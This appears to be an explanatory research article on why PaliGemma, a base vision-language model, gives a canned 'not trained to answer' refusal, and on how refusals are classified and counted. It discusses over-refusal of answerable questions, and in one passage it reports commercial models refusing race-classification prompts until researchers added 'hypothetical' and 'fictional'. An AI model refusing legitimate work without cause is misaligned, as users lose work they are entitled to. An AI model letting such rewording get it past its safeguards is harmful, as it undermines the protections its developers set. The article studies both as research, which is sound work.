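# Why base vision-language models refuse ambiguous questions, and how this differs from the language models they are built on

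## What is a base vision-language model, and what counts as a refusal?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. Developers usually build one by joining an image encoder to an existing language model and training the pair on captions, questions about pictures and similar material. A base model is the model at the end of this pretraining, before anyone tunes it to follow instructions, hold a conversation or refuse harmful requests. While a base language model continues whatever text it receives, a base VLM performs the tasks from its training, such as captioning a picture when prompted for a caption.

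Neither job obviously involves declining to answer. Language models learn to refuse during post-training, the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, as von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues write in *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024). Yet PaliGemma, which Google released as a base VLM in 2024, sometimes outputs "Sorry, as a base VLM I am not trained to answer this question". *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) found that this was its most common reply to a set of unanswerable questions. The apology and the first person are typical of a chatbot, but Google's published recipe for the base model includes no chatbot training.

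### PaliGemma's parts

*PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner et al., 2024) describes a model with three components. The image encoder, SigLIP, has about 400 million parameters and was trained to match pictures with the right text. It turns a picture into a sequence of vectors, called tokens. The language model is Gemma 2B, using the raw pretrained checkpoint (a saved set of weights) rather than the instruction-tuned version. A single linear layer connects the two by giving each image token the same number of dimensions as Gemma's word vectors. More elaborate connectors showed no clear advantage in early experiments.

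PaliGemma resizes every picture to a fixed square. At 224 pixels a side the picture becomes 256 tokens, and at 896 pixels it becomes 4,096. These image tokens go first. Then comes the prefix, which holds the question or the name of the task, then a line break as a separator, and then the suffix, which is the text the model has to produce. Every image and prefix token can draw on every other, so the processing of the picture already depends on the question. The suffix grows one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it:

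p(s₁, …, sₙ | image, prefix) = ∏ₜ p(sₜ | image, prefix, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

PaliGemma therefore generates a refusal the same way it generates any other suffix, with no separate component that decides whether to answer. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it prints the whole apology if each token of the apology is the most probable at its step. The sample code on Google's model card uses greedy decoding.

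### Training stages and checkpoints

In Stage 0, the image encoder and the language model are pretrained separately, and Beyer and colleagues used existing pretrained versions of both. Stage 1 joins them and trains the whole network on 1 billion examples from a mixture of image tasks, at a resolution of 224 pixels. Many VLM builders freeze the image encoder at this stage, keeping its weights fixed. Beyer and colleagues trained both the encoder and the language model, but they raised the encoder's learning rate slowly to protect it from bad early training signals from a language model that had never seen images. Because the language model was also trained, the version inside PaliGemma is no longer exactly the original Gemma 2B.

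Stage 2 continues with the same tasks at higher resolution, using 50 million examples at 448 pixels and then 10 million at 896. It gives more weight to tasks that need fine detail and raises the limit on text length from 128 tokens to 512. Stage 3, called transfer, fine-tunes the resulting model for a particular task. *PaliGemma 2* (Steiner, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) repeats the recipe with the newer Gemma 2 at sizes of 3, 10 and 28 billion parameters, again starting from raw checkpoints "without post-training steps".

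The name PaliGemma therefore covers three kinds of checkpoint. The pretrained checkpoints from Stages 1 and 2 are the base models proper. Beyer and colleagues concede that these are not "user (or benchmark) friendly", and Google advises users in its model card to fine-tune them first. The fine-tuned checkpoints each specialise in one benchmark. The mix checkpoint was fine-tuned on several benchmarks at once, along with detailed captions and long question-answering data, and Google recommends it for interactive testing. Beyer and colleagues describe the mix as a step towards instruction tuning, not instruction tuning itself.

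Curious users are therefore most likely to try the mix checkpoint, whose refusals are the hardest to interpret because they could come from pretraining or from the fine-tuning data. If a report names only "PaliGemma" and not the checkpoint, readers can't tell whether fine-tuning could have caused the refusal.

### Kinds of refusal

Suppose a photograph shows a woman at a market stall holding an unlabeled brown glass bottle, and the question is "What is in the bottle?" The replies below are invented.

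| Kind of reply | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | Declines because the request seems harmful | "I can't help identify substances that may be dangerous." |
| Abstention | Declines for lack of evidence or knowledge | "The glass is dark and has no label, so the photo doesn't show it." |
| Scope refusal | Declines on the ground that training did not cover such questions | "I was not trained to answer questions about packaging." |
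| Hedging | Gives an answer and casts doubt on it | "I can't be certain, but it is probably olive oil." |
| Failure to follow the prompt | Neither answers nor declines | "woman at a market stall" |

PaliGemma's sentence is worded as a scope refusal. It is also a canned refusal, meaning that the words stay the same whatever the question. However, the wording is weak evidence of what caused the refusal. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* that a refusal does not establish that a model has recognised missing evidence. Similarly, a network can output "I am not trained to answer this" without any internal estimate of what its training covered.

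Published schemes classify refusals differently. Von Recum and colleagues divide them into "should not", such as when a request breaks a law or policy, and "cannot", which includes missing skills, missing input or output channels, invalid premises and missing information. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort refusals by whether the reply cites capacity, policy or ethics. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, use safety, capability limits, underspecified requests and over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request that deserved an answer. Suresh and colleagues distinguish evidence-based, safety and generic refusals.

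Under those definitions, PaliGemma's sentence counts as a missing skill, a capacity-based refusal, a capability limit or a generic refusal, depending on the scheme. The last label also covers a bare "I won't answer that". All four schemes come from work on instruction-tuned models or the data used to tune them, so applying them to a base model is questionable.

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, use "abstention" for any refusal to answer, including refusals of harmful requests. The narrower sense in the table is more useful here because different kinds of refusal may well have different causes. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examined the internals of language models and concluded that knowledge-based and safety-based refusals share a commitment to refuse, which then takes a form specific to each type. It did not include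 scope refusals in the comparison.

Hedged replies are the hardest to classify. Wen and colleagues call a reply that disclaims and then guesses "partial abstention". Suresh and colleagues count hedged answers as attempted answers, but separately flag any reply that mixes refusal language with a real attempt. After one kind of preference tuning, up to 33.2% of the replies from InternVL3-2B, a small instruction-tuned VLM, mixed the two. Wen and colleagues treat replies that ignore or reframe the question as failures to follow instructions, not as abstentions.

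### Kinds of question

The same photograph can illustrate all three kinds of question. "How big is it?" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which object is meant, or whether to answer in centimetres, in litres or with a rough description such as "quite big". "What is in the bottle?" is clear but unanswerable, because neither the picture nor general knowledge settles it. If a price tag is visible, "What would three bottles cost with a fifth off?" is clear and can be answered from the picture. But it is out of scope for a model trained only on captioning and simple questions about objects, whose training may have included nothing like it.

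Studies often group these together. Suresh and colleagues used 900 "visually unanswerable" questions from a benchmark called MoHoBench, of which 305 are subjective or philosophical, 222 depend on missing context, 188 rest on a false premise and 185 contain vague descriptions. Only the vague ones, about a fifth, are clearly ambiguous in the sense above. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) groups missing information, nonsense, underspecification and false assumptions under the single heading "not definitively answerable" in its instructions to human participants.

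Multiple-choice benchmarks add another meaning. According to *Dr. No* (2026), UNK-VQA makes questions unanswerable by swapping nouns, changing attributes or pairing a question with the wrong scene, while one part of MM-UPD keeps a sound question but deletes the correct option from the list.

VisionTrap, the source of the PaliGemma finding, asks questions such as what a mechanical horse consumes to keep its machinery running. This question is clear, but it is about something that does not exist. The best-known evidence for the canned refusal therefore concerns unanswerable questions, and any claim about ambiguous ones needs other evidence.

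### Counting refusals

Refusals that always use the same sentence are easy to count by searching the outputs for that string. Refusals with other wordings are harder to detect. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common automatic methods: keyword search, a trained classifier and a general language model acting as judge. It notes that off-the-shelf classifiers are trained on generic data and may not fit the refusals of a particular application. Keyword lists can also fit poorly. A list with only "I cannot" and "I'm unable" would miss PaliGemma's sentence, which contains neither phrase, and would wrongly count "I cannot be certain, but it is probably olive oil" as a refusal.

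A model acting as judge handles paraphrase better than phrase matching does, but it can mislabel many hedged answers as refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) combined phrase matching with a small Gemma 3 judge to find refusals in answers to survey questions. Three people read 500 replies that the judge had labelled refusals and decided by majority vote that 136 of them (27.2%) contained a substantive answer. In these replies, the model answering the survey typically said it didn't know and then gave a number. Because the readers saw only replies already labelled refusals, the check could not measure how many refusals the judge had missed.

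Li and colleagues got much better agreement. Their judge matched human labels on 95 of 100 replies for whether the model had complied, and on 72 of 77 for the reason it gave. But those were replies to harmful requests, which models tend to refuse bluntly, and blunt refusals are probably easier to label than the half-answers in the survey study.

Human labels are the usual standard for identifying refusals, but they depend on the labelling guidelines. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), three authors labelled 50 replies under guidelines that count a reply as a non-refusal if it "reports that the request is impossible". By that rule, "the photo doesn't show what is in the bottle" could well be a non-refusal, though Suresh and colleagues would call it an evidence-based refusal. Under the judge prompt in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a model abstains appropriately when it recognises that an answer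 is unknown or outside its knowledge, and explanations of why it cannot answer are accepted. PaliGemma's canned sentence might well count as appropriate abstention on an unanswerable question, even if the model would have given the same reply to an answerable one. The judge prompt in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) has a separate rule for underspecified questions, which requires the model to decline because the request is unclear.

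Some researchers avoid having to interpret free-text answers by offering an explicit option such as "unanswerable". *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) objects that this measures a judgement the prompt has asked for, not whether a model abstains unprompted. The option's wording can also change the result substantially. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model looking at foggy images chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" 85% of the time, but "I don't know" only 53% of the time. Two other models showed no such drop. A fourth, Smol-2.2B, chose the longer option on 96% of questions about perfectly clear images.

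That last result shows why a refusal count needs answerable questions as a control. Saadat and colleagues told models to return the number 5 if a question had no certain answer. LLaVA, an instruction-tuned VLM, did so on 96.7% of the unanswerable questions when the prompt listed no answer options, the best score of the four models in that comparison. It also did so on 97.2% of 1,000 ordinary answerable ones, and the researchers concluded that it had not understood the prompt. Wen and colleagues give a measure that exposes the problem, abstention precision, which is the share of all abstentions that were correct:

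precision = correct abstentions / (correct abstentions + false refusals)

With equal numbers of both kinds of question, LLaVA's rates give a score of 0.967 / (0.967 + 0.972), or about 50%, the same as a program that always printed 5.

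## When does PaliGemma give its canned refusal?

The only known publication to quote PaliGemma's canned refusal is VisionTrap, the same study by Saadat and colleagues in which LLaVA abstained on nearly everything. It gives only one count of these refusals, for one kind of picture and one long prompt. Other reports suggest that PaliGemma often answers ordinary questions, but most don't make clear which checkpoint they used.

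### The VisionTrap test

Saadat and colleagues gathered 300 unrealistic pictures and paired each with five questions, for 1,500 questions. They used image generators to make pictures of surreal scenes, such as soup served in a shoe, and of animals fused with objects. The rest show fictional or mythological figures and came from public websites. A second person checked whether each question could reasonably be answered from its picture. The researchers also wrote four answer options for each question, deliberately leaving out anything true or plausible.

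Some of the questions labeled "unanswerable" arguably have answers. One asks how the shoe holds the soup without spilling, given that it was designed as footwear, and a person could reply that a shoe is a container of sorts. Another asks how Zeus generates electricity, which has an answer in Greek myth but not in physics, and the question does not specify which is wanted. Such questions are at least partly ambiguous, but the study does not separate them from the rest.

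The model had to give an option number and a one-line justification. The prompt included a note that the answer was for research only and would not affect real decisions. The question and options were followed by an instruction to return the number 5 if the answer "aligns with uncertain answers", and then by five sample replies. These included "The answer is unknown." and "The answer is uncertain.", and the other three were similar short statements that nobody knows the answer or that no firm answer exists.

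For PaliGemma, Saadat and colleagues report results only for 500 questions about surreal pictures, asked with the answer options. They list the six most common replies:

| PaliGemma's reply | Count | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, as a base VLM I am not trained to answer this question." | 245 | 49.0% |
| "The answer is uncertain." | 138 | 27.6% |
| "The answer is not relevant to the question." | 35 | 7.0% |
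| "The answer is not available." | 27 | 5.4% |
| "The answer is not a question." | 16 | 3.2% |
| "The answer is not known." | 15 | 3.0% |
| Replies not listed | 24 | 4.8% |

The paper says that PaliGemma gave the canned refusal to "the majority" of the 500 questions, but the count is 245, or 49%. That is a majority only of the 476 replies in the list (51.5%). The error makes no practical difference, since about half is a very high rate for any fixed sentence.

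The second most common reply matches one of the prompt's samples word for word, so PaliGemma probably copied it. The other four listed replies also begin with "The answer is", as two of the samples do, and may be variations on the same phrase. But nothing in the prompt resembles the canned refusal, and the prompt never mentions a base VLM, so PaliGemma must have learned the sentence, or pieces of it, in training.

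### What the 49% measures

Saadat and colleagues counted a response as an abstention when the model returned the number 5. On surreal questions with options, GPT-4o abstained 48.4% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.2%, GPT-4.1 25.8% and LLaVA 4%. If the canned refusal counted as abstention, PaliGemma would match GPT-4o. If "The answer is uncertain." also counted, PaliGemma would have by far the highest rate, at 76.6%.

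The researchers instead concluded that PaliGemma had failed to interpret the prompt as intended, and replies like "The answer is not a question." support this conclusion. They present the six replies as PaliGemma's "justifications" but don't report which option numbers, if any, came with them, so a reader can't tell whether the apology was the whole output or followed a chosen answer.

The missing decoding method matters too. Let qᵢ be the probability that PaliGemma gives the canned refusal to question i. The expected number of refusals is then

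q₁ + q₂ + … + q₅₀₀

Under greedy decoding, the same input always produces the same output, so each qᵢ is either 0 or 1, which means 245 particular questions always trigger the sentence and the other 255 never do. If the researchers sampled the outputs at random, every question could have had a probability of about 0.49, and there would be no special class of questions to explain. Judging from the counts, greedy decoding seems more likely, because six exact strings cover 95% of the replies and random sampling would normally produce more variety.

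If decoding was greedy, whether PaliGemma apologized or gave another reply depended on the question, the options or the picture, since the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The study divides its surreal questions into five types, covering an object's function, components, structural stability, materials and sensory properties. The paper does not break down PaliGemma's 245 refusals by type, though doing so might have shown what triggered them.

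### Was it the question or the prompt?

PaliGemma received strange questions in a strange format, and either could have caused the refusals. Google's *Introducing PaliGemma 2 mix*, which announces the second-generation mix checkpoints, uses the seven-word prompt "answer en where is the cow standing?" as its example of question answering, where "en" stands for English. The VisionTrap prompt has more than 70 words of fixed wording before the question or options are added, and it includes the kind of instructions people write for chatbots. The full prompt probably exceeded the 128-token limit of PaliGemma's Stage 1.

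To separate the two causes, we would need to test PaliGemma on ordinary questions in the long format and surreal questions in the short one. Saadat and colleagues did neither. They gave their 1,000 ordinary questions, taken from the standard VQA v2 benchmark, only to LLaVA, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini. They also didn't test Gemma, so we can't tell from their study whether PaliGemma's canned refusals predate its image training.

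LLaVA's results show how much the prompt format can matter. When the prompt listed no answer options, LLaVA abstained on about 97% of both answerable and unanswerable questions. With options, it abstained on at most 4% of the questions in any picture category and mostly chose option 1. The likely reason is that the version without options still asked for an option number, and the only one it mentioned was 5, the number for abstaining. LLaVA may have returned whatever number was easiest to pick up from the prompt.

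PaliGemma may have done something similar, since its 138 identical replies of "The answer is uncertain." look very much like LLaVA's 5s. It can't have copied the canned refusal, but the unfamiliar format could still have triggered it. If so, PaliGemma would refuse ordinary questions in that format at a similar rate. A low rate would point to the content of the surreal questions. Until someone runs that control, the 49% can't count as a rate of false refusals or as evidence that PaliGemma recognises unanswerable questions.

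### Reports on ordinary requests

The closest thing to a user report of the canned refusal is *Weird output* (MoonRide, 2024), a discussion thread on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. MoonRide had given PaliGemma's public demo a piece of digital art and asked for a brief description. *From Intention to Execution* (2025), a study of robot-control models, used plain questions to test whether PaliGemma understood reworded instructions before it was fine-tuned to move a robot arm. The table compares these two reports with VisionTrap.

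| Report | Checkpoint | Prompt | Picture | Decoding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saadat and colleagues | Not stated | Long, with four options and sample replies | Surreal, AI-generated | Not stated | Canned refusal on 245 of 500 questions |
| MoonRide | Mix | Request for a brief description | Digital artwork | Not stated | "Pretty weird output", posted as a screenshot |
| *From Intention to Execution* | Not stated | Request to state the robot's task in a short sentence, then direct questions | First frame of a robot scene | Not stated | Answers, some wrong, and repeated instructions |

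Nobody in MoonRide's thread typed out the weird output, so the text alone doesn't show that it was the canned refusal, but a reply from a member of Google's organisation on the site makes that plausible. This person explained that the mix checkpoint gives short answers grounded in the picture and, when it can't, falls back on "unanswerable" or "the answer like above one". So the output in the screenshot was a fallback worded differently from "unanswerable".

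The same person then tried the prompt "caption", apparently on the same artwork, and posted the result as an example of how to use the model. This result casts doubt on the explanation, because if the mix checkpoint could caption the artwork, the picture itself was probably not the obstacle. The plain-English wording more likely caused the refusal, since the mix checkpoint had learned captioning from examples that used the prompt "caption". MoonRide objected that a good base model should handle clear instructions in plain English, and that this had been the first test image. One picture and two prompts are too little evidence to be sure, but the exchange suggests that wording alone can make the mix checkpoint give a fallback response instead of an answer.

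The robot study is evidence against this, because PaliGemma answered its plain-English prompts. It worked out many of the reworded tasks, which involved putting a carrot on a plate or a spoon on a towel. But it tended strongly to repeat the instruction, so the researchers were unsure whether it had understood. When they asked directly about the objects instead, it did well on questions about appearance and common sense. In one scene with a distracting object, it identified the right target, while the robot-control model built from it often reached for the wrong one. The researchers report mistakes and repetition but no refusals. However, their account covers only two sets of scenes, so they could easily have missed refusals that occur on a small share of ordinary questions.

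*Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) also tested PaliGemma. It compared how several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, classified the race, gender and age of people in photographs, and refusals were the main practical obstacle. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 at first refused every prompt about race. When the researchers added the words "hypothetical" and "fictional", GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash complied, but Gemini 1.5 Pro still refused. The paper doesn't report this problem with PaliGemma, whose prompt included a list of categories to choose from. The GPT-4o and Gemini refusals look like safety refusals, which are learned in post-training, so we would expect a model without that training to comply, as PaliGemma did. Its compliance is weak evidence about the canned refusal, which concerns scope rather than safety.

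### Pretrained checkpoints and PaliGemma 2

None of this establishes that a pretrained PaliGemma checkpoint produces the canned refusal. The words "as a base VLM" are not proof, because the mix checkpoint could output them too. Saadat and colleagues wanted a model that would answer questions without further training, and Google recommends the mix checkpoint for that kind of use, so it is reasonable to guess that they used it.

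Descriptions in other papers don't help much. The face study lists both PaliGemma and GPT-4o as "pre-trained VLMs", so the term there means only that the researchers hadn't trained the models themselves. A reader who took "pre-trained" to mean Google's pretrained checkpoint could easily misjudge where refusals come from.

There is no known report of PaliGemma 2 giving the canned refusal, although researchers have tested it with questions. *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models* (2025) used the original PaliGemma and the 3- and 10-billion-parameter versions of PaliGemma 2 on clips from *Bleeding Edge*, a multiplayer combat game. The questions were about which action or character a clip showed, in yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended forms, and each had one correct label. A canned refusal would count as a wrong answer, so distinguishing refusals from bad guesses would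 require reading the outputs as well as the accuracy scores.

Testing PaliGemma 2 would help show where the apology comes from. Steiner and colleagues changed the language model but kept the training recipe, so if PaliGemma 2 gave the same apology in the same words, the original Gemma 2B would be a less likely source and the shared image training a more likely one. Testing the pretrained and mix checkpoints of each generation on identical questions, with greedy decoding, would also show whether fine-tuning had introduced the apology. Google has released the weights, so the experiment would be easy to run.

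### Other base models

No comparable stock reply is known from any other base VLM, but there seems to have been little effort to find one. The four models that Saadat and colleagues compared in detail are all instruction-tuned assistants. Idefics2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, would allow a more direct comparison because its developers released base, instruction-tuned and chat versions.

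One way to find a canned reply in another model is to ask it several hundred unrelated questions, some of them ordinary, and count identical replies. Short answers such as "yes" or "2" will recur anyway, but a full sentence that recurs across unrelated pictures and questions, as PaliGemma's did 245 times, is a good candidate. This is better than searching for PaliGemma's exact sentence, which would probably find nothing even if the other model had a canned reply of its own.

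## How could a refusal enter base training?

A network can only print a fixed sentence 245 times if it learned that sentence, or most of it, from training text. In PaliGemma's multimodal stages the only text the network learns to produce is the suffix. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability, and Beyer and colleagues compute it on suffix tokens alone:

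loss = −∑ₜ log p(sₜ | image, prefix, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

The PaliGemma paper reports that including the prefix in the loss lowered average performance, so the model was trained with loss on the suffix only. An apology that appeared only in prefixes would therefore not have taught PaliGemma to apologise. Either some training examples had the refusal as their suffix, or the habit came from the language model PaliGemma was built on.

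### The published training tasks

Beyer and colleagues list seven pretraining tasks. Each has its own prefix, so that the different skills don't give the network conflicting signals.

| Task | Prefix | Suffix | Where the suffix comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | "caption" and a language | A caption | Web text in over 100 languages, plus translated captions |
| Reading text | "ocr" | All the text in the picture | A public text-recognition system |
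| Question answering | "answer en" and a question | An English answer | Captions, or rules applied to object labels |
| Question generation | "question", a language and an English answer | A question | Captions |
| Detection | "detect" and object names | Box coordinates | Labels from an automatic detector |
| Segmentation | "segment" and object names | Codes for an object's outline | Automatically generated labels |
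| Captioning a box | "caption" and four coordinates | A caption for that part of the picture | Not specified |

None of the seven descriptions mentions refusals. Question answering is the most obvious place for them, but both of its published sources make them unlikely. One source turns image captions into questions, so the caption normally contains the answer. The other asks about objects in OpenImages, a collection of labelled photographs, using four templates: what objects are in the picture, whether a particular object is there, which of several objects are there, and how many there are. According to Google's *Model page*, handcrafted rules generate these questions and answers. If an object is absent, such a rule would naturally produce "no" rather than an apologetic refusal.

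Stage 2 repeats these tasks, so it adds no new place for a refusal either.

The list is incomplete, though. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the pretraining datasets remain private. They also write that captioning uses "various datasets, including" two that they name, so there may be others. Google's model page lists at least one dataset that the paper's task list doesn't name, a set of pictures and text from Wikipedia called WIT. The public code doesn't complete the list. *Upload 304 files*, a copy of the codebase in which Google trained PaliGemma, includes a guide to the model, which states that most of the released code concerns fine-tuning.

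The pretraining data could include a set of refusals small enough to go unmentioned. If one example in 10,000 had the apology as its suffix, Stage 1 alone would have contained 100,000 such examples. Outsiders can't search the data to check for them.

Google also says it filtered WebLI, the large collection of web pictures and text behind the captioning task, to remove pornographic pictures, pictures paired with offensive or toxic text, and personal details such as social security numbers. These filters only delete material, so they can't teach a refusal. On the same page, Google reports human evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, but it presents both as tests and describes no later training on refusals.

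### The mix checkpoint's extra data

The mix checkpoint had further training, and its documentation is vaguer. Beyer and colleagues say its data covered only a subset of their benchmark tasks, but the guide in *Upload 304 files* describes "a mixture of all our transfer tasks", and elsewhere "a wide variety of data". The developers also added long question-answering data, but neither account identifies who or what wrote the answers.

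This text is the least documented part of PaliGemma's training data that we know contains answers to questions. It was meant to change how the model responds to users. According to the guide, the developers balanced the mixture to make the checkpoint "nice to use". The guide's suggested prompts include "describe this image in great detail, please", which is much closer to how people address a chatbot than "caption en".

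The second generation shows a similar pattern. Hugging Face's launch post *PaliGemma 2 Mix* (2025) reports that open-ended prompts work better with the mix checkpoints than the old task prefixes do. For this to be true, free-form questions must have been fairly common in the fine-tuning data. The post doesn't mention refusals, but a developer would most naturally put them in a dataset of free-form questions.

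### Inheritance from Gemma

PaliGemma might have inherited its refusals from Gemma 2B, since PaliGemma's own pretraining doesn't erase what the language model learned. When Beyer and colleagues reset parts of the network to untrained weights before Stage 1, performance dropped sharply, so PaliGemma relies on what its components learned earlier.

But a refusal inherited from Gemma 2B should describe a text model, with something like "As an AI language model, I cannot see images", perhaps worded differently for different questions. Gemma 2B had no image encoder, so calling itself a VLM would have been false. PaliGemma also started from the raw checkpoint, before any tuning that would have taught Gemma to talk about itself as an assistant.

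Even if raw Gemma 2B does decline some questions, that would explain only the general form of the apology. PaliGemma could have picked up "Sorry" and "I am not trained to" from Gemma's training text, but "base VLM" would still need another source. A model composing its own apology would probably sometimes mention the picture or the question. The single sentence that Saadat and colleagues counted looks more like it was memorised whole.

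### Chatbot text from the web

Web pages contain a lot of chatbot-written text, including refusals. If such text appeared beside a picture, PaliGemma could have learned it as a caption. Screenshots are another possible source, because the text-reading task would pair a screenshot of a chatbot's apology with a suffix containing that apology.

The wording doesn't fit this explanation well either. Copied chatbot text should contain many variants of the phrases that popular chatbots use, but "base VLM" is researchers' jargon that a public chatbot would have little reason to use. The sentence would also have to recur often in the training data for the network to memorise it word for word.

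The datasets' dates make this route even less likely. CC3M-35L is a set of translated captions whose English originals date from 2018, and WIT dates from 2021. Google introduced WebLI in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, although the model page doesn't date the portions that PaliGemma used. Google also filtered WebLI for content quality, which may have removed some machine-written text.

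The task prefixes are another problem for the idea that the model learned to refuse from screenshots. It would have learned to produce an apology after the prefix "ocr" and a picture of that apology, which makes it harder to explain why it would apologize when asked about soup in a shoe. Training examples that answer questions with refusals would explain this more directly.

### "Unanswerable" labels

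Some question-answering datasets mark questions that have no answer. VizWiz, which contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, uses the label "unanswerable". Training on VizWiz should teach a model to output that one word.

PaliGemma's mix checkpoint apparently uses "unanswerable" as one of its fallback answers, according to the member of Google's organisation in the thread that MoonRide started. The likely source is VizWiz, one of the benchmarks on which Beyer and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma. We can't be certain that VizWiz was in the mix, because the mix covered only a subset of the benchmarks according to the paper, but all of them according to the guide in the codebase.

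The pretrained checkpoints can't have learned anything directly from VizWiz, because Beyer and colleagues kept all their fine-tuning datasets out of pretraining and removed near-duplicates of the pictures. A private pretraining dataset could have had similar labels, but a model trained on those would also predict a short label, and nobody would label a photograph "Sorry, as a base VLM I am not trained to answer this question".

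The counts from VisionTrap also suggest that replying "unanswerable" and giving the canned refusal are separate habits. PaliGemma gave the canned refusal on about half of the 500 questions. "Unanswerable" isn't among its six most common replies, and the sixth appeared 15 times, so the label appeared at most 15 times, even though VisionTrap chose the questions for being unanswerable. If this was the mix checkpoint, its habit of giving the VizWiz label hardly showed with the long prompt.

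### Answers from a chat model

Many developers get training data by using a stronger model to write questions and answers about pictures. The stronger model sometimes refuses, and if nobody removes those replies, the new model learns to refuse as well. Refusals from this source should resemble the stronger model's, with references to an AI assistant or a language model, or to the picture being unclear.

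Beyer and colleagues come close to ruling out chatbot-written data in PaliGemma's pretraining. They contrast PaliGemma with LLaVA, whose developers used instruction data written by GPT-4, and state that none of PaliGemma's pretraining tasks "is the output of a larger commercial VLM". Taken literally, that doesn't exclude the output of a text-only chat model, a small VLM or a non-commercial one. PaliGemma's pretraining does use plenty of machine output, including generated questions, machine translations and automatic object labels, but none of the systems described is a chatbot.

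The statement also covers only the pretraining tasks, so a chat model could have written the long question-answering data for the mix checkpoint without contradicting it. This wouldn't explain the refusal's wording, because a commercial assistant wouldn't normally describe itself as a base VLM. Someone would have had to ask for that sentence, for example by instructing the chat model to return it for any question outside a given range. A person would then have written the refusal, and the chat model's output would only have determined which questions received it.

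### Examples written on purpose

This leaves the possibility that a developer wrote the sentence as the correct answer to certain questions. A training example might pair a photograph with a request for legal advice and give the apology as the suffix. A refusal learned from such examples should use one fixed wording and describe the model accurately, as PaliGemma's does.

The refusal's vocabulary also matches PaliGemma's documentation. Beyer and colleagues call PaliGemma "an open base VLM without instruction tuning". In the card for one of the pretrained checkpoints, *paligemma 3b pt 224*, Google writes that these models "are not designed to be used directly". The canned refusal has much the same meaning, but is in the first person. Text copied from the web or from another company's chatbot would have matched the documentation only by coincidence.

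This is the best explanation of the five, but the only evidence for it is the sentence's wording. No one has shown that a published dataset contains the sentence, and no documentation describes such examples.

It is also doubtful that the refusal examples were part of pretraining. Beyer and colleagues write that pretraining "focused solely on density of learning signal, as opposed to usable interface". A canned refusal provides little learning signal. Once the network has memorised the sentence, every token after the first few has a probability near 1 and adds almost nothing to the loss, so all that remains to learn is when to refuse. A detailed caption of the same photograph would teach the network far more. Developers with these priorities had no evident reason to add refusals.

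Google had different incentives with the mix checkpoint. It was intended for demos, in which strangers type whatever they like and a polite refusal is less embarrassing than a nonsensical answer. Teaching the model to refuse wouldn't have taken many examples either. In separate experiments on fine-tuning with limited data, Beyer and colleagues found that 256 examples were enough to bring most tasks within 20% of the score from the full dataset, and that 64 were often enough for a prototype. Those experiments taught one task at a time, so a refusal set inside a large mixture might need more. Even a few thousand examples would be easy to produce, though, and could easily go unmentioned in a paper.

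The mix isn't a base model by the developers' own definition, so "as a base VLM" would be slightly wrong if they wrote the sentence for that checkpoint. This is evidence against the mix as the source, but they may have used the term loosely, since the mix isn't an instruction-tuned model either. Fine-tuning for the mix still seems more likely than pretraining to have introduced the refusal. If it did, the best-known refusal by a "base" VLM didn't come from base training. This conclusion would be wrong if someone reproduced the sentence on a pretrained checkpoint.

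### What the developers have said

None of the documents discussed here explains the canned refusal. The PaliGemma guide in *Upload 304 files* doesn't mention refusals, and neither does Google's announcement of the PaliGemma 2 mix checkpoints.

The closest thing to an explanation is the May 2024 reply to MoonRide, which calls the odd output a fallback. The reply mentions the mix checkpoint's benchmark datasets, but it doesn't connect the fallback to any of them or say whether it was intentional.

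The account is labelled as a member of Google's organisation on Hugging Face, but its owner may not have trained the model. The reply presents fallback answers as known and expected behaviour of the mix checkpoint. That fits deliberate training somewhat better than an accident, though someone who had only used the model a lot could have written the same thing.

### A way to tell the routes apart

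Because the weights are public, researchers could test these explanations without seeing the training data or needing the model to refuse. They could start the suffix with "Sorry, as a base" and measure the probability of each remaining token of the refusal, using the formula for the loss.

A model that had memorised the sentence should give "VLM" and each word after it a probability close to 1, across many unrelated pictures. The test would need to compare a pretrained PaliGemma checkpoint, the mix checkpoint made from it, and raw Gemma 2B, which would get the same words without a picture.

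- If all three complete the sentence confidently, Gemma is the probable source.
- If both PaliGemma checkpoints do and Gemma doesn't, the sentence entered during multimodal pretraining.
- If only the mix checkpoint does, it entered during fine-tuning.

The test wouldn't identify who wrote the sentence, and some of the later words, such as "to answer this question", are easy to guess from the earlier ones. The most informative token is "VLM", because it is rare and a model that hadn't memorised the sentence would have many likelier ways to continue.

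### Instruction data in other models' pretraining

PaliGemma's developers kept instruction data out of pretraining, at least in the tasks they disclosed. If other VLM developers included it, their "base" models could have learned to refuse from that data.

LLaVA was trained in two stages. In the first, its developers froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the layer connecting them, with ordinary picture captions as the answers. In the second, they also trained the language model, using instruction data generated by GPT-4. The finished model could therefore have learned an assistant's refusals from GPT-4's text, but a checkpoint from the first stage could not. The amount of data also matters. A thousand stray refusals would make up 0.1% of the roughly 1 million examples in LLaVA's multimodal pretraining, but 0.0001% of the 1 billion in PaliGemma's.

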